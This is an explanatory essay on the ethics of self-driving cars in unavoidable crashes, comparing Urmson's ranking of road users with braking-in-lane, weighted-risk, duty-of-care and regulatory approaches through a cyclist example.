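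Urmson partly conceded the point in 2019 when he said that some people might refuse to ride in such a car, but he did not say how much danger the car would put its passengers in to protect someone else.

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan investigated this reluctance in six surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which the journal Science published in 2016. Participants strongly agreed that cars should minimise casualties, even at their passengers' expense, with a median rating of 85 on a 100-point scale. Only 67 per cent expected manufacturers to program them that way. The researchers called people's wish to own a self-protective car a social dilemma, because everyone is better off if other people buy the self-sacrificing kind.

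The third survey asked people to imagine being in the car alone, with a co-worker or with their family. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants were more willing to buy the self-protective car when they imagined having company, but slightly preferred the casualty-minimising one when they imagined being alone. The fifth survey asked 376 people about laws that would enforce self-sacrifice, in scenarios where a human driver or an algorithm could save one or ten pedestrians. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) reports that respondents did not approve of such laws and would be less willing to buy a self-driving car if they were in force.

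These surveys bear on Urmson's order only indirectly. A car that minimises casualties would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians. A strict avoidance order would also sacrifice four passengers for one cyclist, and buyers would presumably like that even less. On the other hand, respondents had to consider a sacrifice that hardly any of them will ever face, which probably exaggerates their reluctance. The questions were also about buying a car, and someone who hails a driverless taxi for a ten-minute trip may not think about this at all.

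### The demand for disclosure

Passengers and cyclists had no reliable way to find out a car's priorities. John M. Simpson (Wayne Simpson in Ethics Alarms) of Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, raised this with Google in April 2016 at a public meeting of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. He presented Google with ten questions and a steering wheel, which The Auto Channel (2016) reports he gave to Urmson. In the third question, he asked whether Google would publish its algorithms and whether its car would put its occupants or pedestrians first.

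Urmson had partly answered this a month earlier, when he ranked avoiding pedestrians above avoiding vehicles and fixed objects. But he had not said where the car's occupants ranked, which was what Simpson was asking.

In November, Simpson took the demand to the regulator, which had asked manufacturers in its new policy to report voluntarily on 15 issues, including ethics. In prepared testimony quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *NHTSA Must Enact Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Robot Cars*, he called for a binding standard requiring "full disclosure of the robot's algorithms that would make such a profound decision". Otherwise, he argued, companies would program cars to limit their own liability.

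Simpson was right that the public should know a car's priorities, but publishing the algorithms would be a poor way to reveal them. Few people could work them out from source code, and fewer still from a neural network. A company would do better to publish the severities it uses, any limits it never lets the car cross, and what the car does in a standard set of test cases. Teller and Lombrozo's table takes up less than a page, and anyone who reads it can object to a specific value, such as the one for a missed turn.

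### Whether the order suits a heavy truck

Urmson developed the order for small city cars, and none of the four versions mentions trucks. On Fridman's podcast, he said that a truck with a 70,000-pound load at 70 miles an hour has "just an incredible amount of kinetic energy". He was explaining why Aurora planned to start in cities, but that energy also raises a difficulty for the order. Because kinetic energy rises in proportion to weight and with the square of speed, a 70,000-pound vehicle at that speed has about 180 times the energy of a 3,000-pound car at 25 miles an hour.

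A car protects its occupants much less well against that much energy. Suppose the truck has braked but still hits a stationary 3,500-pound car at 46 miles an hour, and the two move off together. The car's speed jumps by about 44 miles an hour almost instantly, while the truck slows by about 2. Urmson put vehicles second because they protect their occupants, but that reason is much weaker here. The wording of the order also becomes important. If the second class includes only "moving things", a queue of stopped traffic falls into the bottom class, even though a truck should try especially hard to avoid hitting it.

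Ranking walls last among the things to avoid is easier to justify for a truck in one respect. If nobody is in the cab, steering into a barrier sacrifices cargo but no passengers, so the objection from Urmson's critics no longer applies. But a loaded truck could break through the barrier into oncoming traffic or block several lanes behind it, harming people in other vehicles. Weighted risk can account for this by adding the likely injuries beyond the barrier to the expected harm of hitting it, and by treating a collision with a car as much closer in severity to one with a pedestrian. A strict order can't make either adjustment without changing its ranking.

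## What others would have the car do instead

Suppose a cyclist runs a red light in front of a self-driving car. Braking alone will not prevent a collision, and the only way to swerve is into a car with people in it. If the self-driving car followed Urmson's ranking strictly, it would hit the other car, because cyclists are in the top class and vehicles are in the second. Several engineers, lawyers and ethicists who share Urmson's doubts about the trolley problem would have the car do something else, or think the important decision comes earlier. Most of them are discussing trolley cases in general, not responding to Urmson.

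### Brake and stay in the lane

Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the Alphabet division that housed Google's car project, as saying in 2016 that the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes. His reasons were that the software is more confident about things directly ahead of the car and controls the car more precisely when braking hard than when swerving. He said only a "pretty extreme situation" would call for anything else. Chatham's answer is compatible with Urmson's order if Google meant the order for such situations, but then the order would rarely have affected what its cars did.

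Brad Templeton, who writes and lectures about self-driving cars, uses traffic law to reach a similar answer in the 2016 blog post *Yikes*. In the cyclist case, Templeton would have the car brake without swerving. Traffic law determines who has the right of way, and Templeton doubts that any company would program a car to deliberately leave its own right of way and hit somebody unless the law required it. Developers will also have done little testing on pavements or in oncoming traffic, so the car would be least reliable there.

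Templeton also thinks a better answer would save hardly anyone. He guesses that hundreds of billions of miles pass between crashes in which a driver cannot escape but can choose whom to hurt. If one happened every 300 billion miles, American drivers would face about 11 such choices a year. Making the choice well could require new abilities, such as counting the people in other vehicles, and developing them could delay cars that save lives. Templeton concedes that the public may condemn a company whose car stayed in its lane and hit a child when it had an obviously better option.

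Patrick Lin argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) that braking is not always the safest move. On a wet road, or with another vehicle close behind, it may be safer to steer around an obstacle, or to drive over it if it is small. Experts estimate that deer cause more than a million crashes a year in the United States, and Lin says that whether to brake hard for one depends on the road surface and on the size and speed of the vehicle behind. If a heavy truck is tailgating the self-driving car, braking hard for a cyclist could injure the car's passengers.

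These examples refute a rule of always braking, but Chatham said "almost always". None of them shows that the car should drive into an occupied vehicle. Lin himself says that swerving into oncoming traffic may be the worst option when the car cannot tell what it would hit or how many people are inside.

### Put a number on each risk

Noah Goodall, the transportation researcher who said that cars would have to slow to a crawl to guarantee a pedestrian's safety, proposed a different approach in 2016. He cites the newspaper report of Urmson's Volpe talk, but only as an example of press coverage of the subject. He objects that the trolley problem has come to stand for every ethical question about self-driving cars. Because it assumes perfect knowledge and seems far-fetched, critics can attack it and then dismiss the whole field. He still thinks it is useful for testing a rule against extreme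 cases.

Real software works with probabilities. In one of Goodall's examples, a car's software estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that, if so, she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that the car's blind spot is clear. That means a 63 per cent chance that a pedestrian will run out and a 2 per cent chance that changing lanes will put the car in another vehicle's way.

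Goodall would have the car multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity, as in Google's traffic-light patent. Investigators could then trace a car's decision after a crash, and engineers could adjust the values. But setting those values involves ethical choices. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30. Software that used both figures would treat saving about 707,000 hours of travel time, or 81 years, as worth as much as preventing one death.

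Goodall warns against using the $9.4 million figure when someone is likely to die. Officials use it to compare small risks spread over many people, not to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

Giving extra weight to likely deaths can reverse the answer in the cyclist case. Suppose that braking leaves the cyclist with a 60 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives each of four people in the other car a 20 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 if the car brakes and 0.8 if it swerves, so the car brakes. If the software squares each probability before adding them up, the scores become 0.36 and 0.16, and the car swerves.

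Other choices are harder to notice. If a car leaves more room behind vehicles that do unusually severe damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy, it may hit small, cheap cars more often, and their owners may be poorer. Goodall also criticises the lane-positioning patent by Dolgov and Urmson because it shifts risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. He wants companies to disclose and justify such behaviour, though he does not conclude that it is always wrong.

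Lin's more basic objection is that a car programmed to prefer one kind of collision is selecting targets. If it must hit one of two motorcyclists, minimising harm means hitting the one with a helmet, who then suffers for having been careful. Urmson's argument that cyclists are "not in armor" has a similar implication, because a car following it would hit another vehicle rather than a cyclist. This is less unfair, since most people don't buy a car mainly for protection in crashes, but the people in the other vehicle could still reasonably ask why their seat belts make them a better target.

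### Follow the duty of care

In a 2015 proposal with Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, supported the same ranking as Urmson. Goodall objected that a car following the ranking might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding another vehicle, instead of braking and accepting a minor crash. By 2022, Gerdes and colleagues from Ford had replaced the ranking with rules drawn from American law.

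D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. They give the car three rules in order of priority:

- It must maintain its duty of care to every road user, and must not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule when that is necessary to avoid an imminent collision.
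- Otherwise, it must obey the traffic rules.

To turn the first rule into software, they define a minimum acceptable distance from other people and vehicles. This distance varies with speed, weather and the type of road user, so it can be larger for a cyclist than for a car. In an emergency, the self-driving car may come closer than this to the person it is already about to hit, but not to anyone else.

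The researchers illustrate this with a pedestrian who steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If someone is coming the other way, it should stay in its lane, brake as hard as it can, and steer as far as the lane allows. By the same reasoning, in the cyclist case the car would hit the cyclist as slowly as it could.

The result often matches Templeton's, but the law the researchers describe requires more of drivers than staying in lane. California courts require drivers to swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision, and a Texas court has held that leaving a lane to avoid a stray cyclist is not an offence if it is prudent.

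Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a car owes care even to someone who runs a red light and should do everything physically possible to avoid a crash, "without dragging anybody else into it". People who follow the rules could then trust that no self-driving car would deliberately swerve into them. He also questioned whether anyone can presume that the people in the other car would be hurt less than the cyclist, an assumption that Urmson's point about armour relies on. Germany's ethics commission similarly prohibits sacrificing people who are not involved, according to *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021).

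The rule has less support in philosophy than the researchers suggest. They cite Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 paper, in which she thought that the bystander may turn the trolley. She later took the opposite view, which fits their rule much better.

D'Amato and colleagues also treat any collision as harm "independent of severity". Taken literally, this means the car should hit the cyclist at whatever speed remains after braking rather than scrape another car's door. It should even hit the cyclist rather than pass the other car closer than the minimum distance. The researchers recognise part of this problem, and warn that setting that distance too high could rule out useful escapes.

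Gerdes's explanation, that the car should settle the conflict with the person who created it, also does not quite match the written rules. Under those rules, the car would still brake in its lane if its own mistake had caused the emergency. The cyclist would then be as innocent as the people in the other car, and the only reason left to protect those people instead would be that they were not yet in danger.

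Streetsblog USA, a news site that campaigns for safer streets, attacked Gerdes's example in November 2025. Nearly a dozen American states let cyclists go through a red light after slowing down and checking that it is safe, known as the Idaho stop, and Streetsblog cites studies in which this reduced crashes. Calling the same act a breach of duty in other states therefore seems arbitrary. Streetsblog also objects to accepting a choice between two victims when a protected bike lane could keep cars and cyclists apart, and argues that the goal should be no deaths.

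The article overstates what Gerdes said. It presents him as arguing that the cyclist's violation would justify the car's decision to "plow into" the cyclist, but he said that the car must try its utmost to avoid the collision. Under the written rules, the car does the same thing whether or not the cyclist's manoeuvre is legal. Protected lanes would prevent many crashes, but cyclists still have to cross junctions, which is where this one happens. The site is right, however, that streets still need to be made safer even if cars have a rule for the last second before a crash.

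### Decide before the emergency

In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), the ethicist Heather Roff draws attention to the software's goals. Roff expects self-driving cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process. The car's sensors cannot detect everything around it, so the software keeps a set of probabilities about what is there. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, counting both immediate and later rewards, then observes what happens and updates the probabilities. It repeats this continually, so it never makes a single choice between two known outcomes.

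Engineers could train such a system on trolley cases, but it would need hundreds or thousands of examples, and somebody would have to label the right answer in each. Roff therefore thinks the moral decisions lie in the rewards and in how engineers trade one goal against another. She also wants people to consider how self-driving cars will affect those who live far from shops or cannot afford the service.

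Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer, made a related complaint early in 2015 in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*. The question Smith had heard most often from journalists, regulators and academics was whom a car should kill, and a working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to the technology. Smith thought the more fundamental question was how safe the cars must be before companies release them, since people will die if companies rush or delay. For emergencies, he suggested weighting simple rules such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane.

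Smith's question about release applies to Urmson's company, Aurora. In the 2021 discussion with Koopman and colleagues, the law professor William Widen criticised Aurora's filing with the American securities regulator. Widen thought it showed an industry unwilling to tell the public whether it would wait until its vehicles were safer than human drivers or deploy them earlier in the hope that they would improve. In a talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes answers that society has already decided how safe is safe enough, through the duties it places on human drivers.

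Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who took part in the same 2021 discussion, compared the problem to teaching a learner driver. A good driver who turns into a narrow street slows down in case something appears. Suppose the cyclist comes into view 15 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a quarter of a second. If the car was travelling at 30 miles an hour, it will still be going at about 14 when it reaches the cyclist, but if it was travelling at 20, it will stop about 6 metres short. Slowing down in advance removes the dilemma but makes journeys longer, and engineers have to decide how much delay to accept at thousands of junctions where no cyclist appears.

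In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), 14 experts advising the European Commission proposed a way to account for vulnerability in such decisions. They would compare the harm each group of road users suffers with the time it spends on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more space, as long as the change did not increase the total harm to any other group. The experts say this would correct an existing inequality without treating a cyclist's safety as more valuable than a driver's.

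The same experts would let these rules for sharing risk determine how a car behaves in a dilemma. The car would then need no separate crash algorithm, but the cyclist and the other driver still wouldn't know what it would do.

European regulators have gone further towards specifying a response. Under approval rules the European Union adopted in 2022, a fully automated car travelling in town at up to 60 kilometres an hour must avoid a cyclist who crosses in plain view at up to 15 kilometres an hour. If the cyclist is faster and the car can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch to reducing the harm only if the manufacturer can show that this makes its occupants and other road users safer. The rules give the example of braking instead of making another manoeuvre. The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

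### The cyclist case with different facts

The original case leaves out how fast the self-driving car would hit the cyclist and what kind of crash the swerve would cause. Adding those details separates the answers:

| Version of the case | Duty of care | Weighted risk | Strict avoidance order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking cuts the speed to 10 mph; swerving causes a fast head-on crash | Hits the cyclist | Hits the cyclist | Hits the other car |
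| Braking leaves the speed at 30 mph; swerving scrapes a stationary car | Hits the cyclist | Hits the other car | Hits the other car |
| As in the second version, but the self-driving car ran the red light | Hits the cyclist | Hits the other car | Hits the other car |
| Braking leaves the speed at 30 mph; swerving narrowly misses the other car | Hits the cyclist | Misses both | Misses both |

Templeton's rule gives the same results as the duty of care in the first three versions. In the fourth, it might allow the swerve, because the car would not be leaving its lane to hit anyone.

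Weighted risk and the strict order disagree only in the first version, where the severity of the two crashes matters more than the type of road user. Gerdes would reply that software cannot predict injuries reliably enough to make this comparison. He is right about close cases, but a car that can measure speeds and positions can usually tell a scrape from a fast head-on crash.

Weighted risk and the duty of care disagree about whether a car may endanger someone who was safe in order to spare another person a worse injury. Better prediction would not settle that disagreement. Fault does not explain it either, since all three approaches give the same answers in the second and third versions.

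The duty of care is most convincing in the first version, where swerving could kill people who had no part in the emergency. It is much less convincing in the second, because few drivers would object to a damaged door if it saved a cyclist's life. A better rule would let the car impose a minor harm on an uninvolved person to prevent a grave one, but never a serious risk of death or injury. The researchers could adopt this rule without returning to a ranking of road users, although their software would have to estimate how severe a collision would be.
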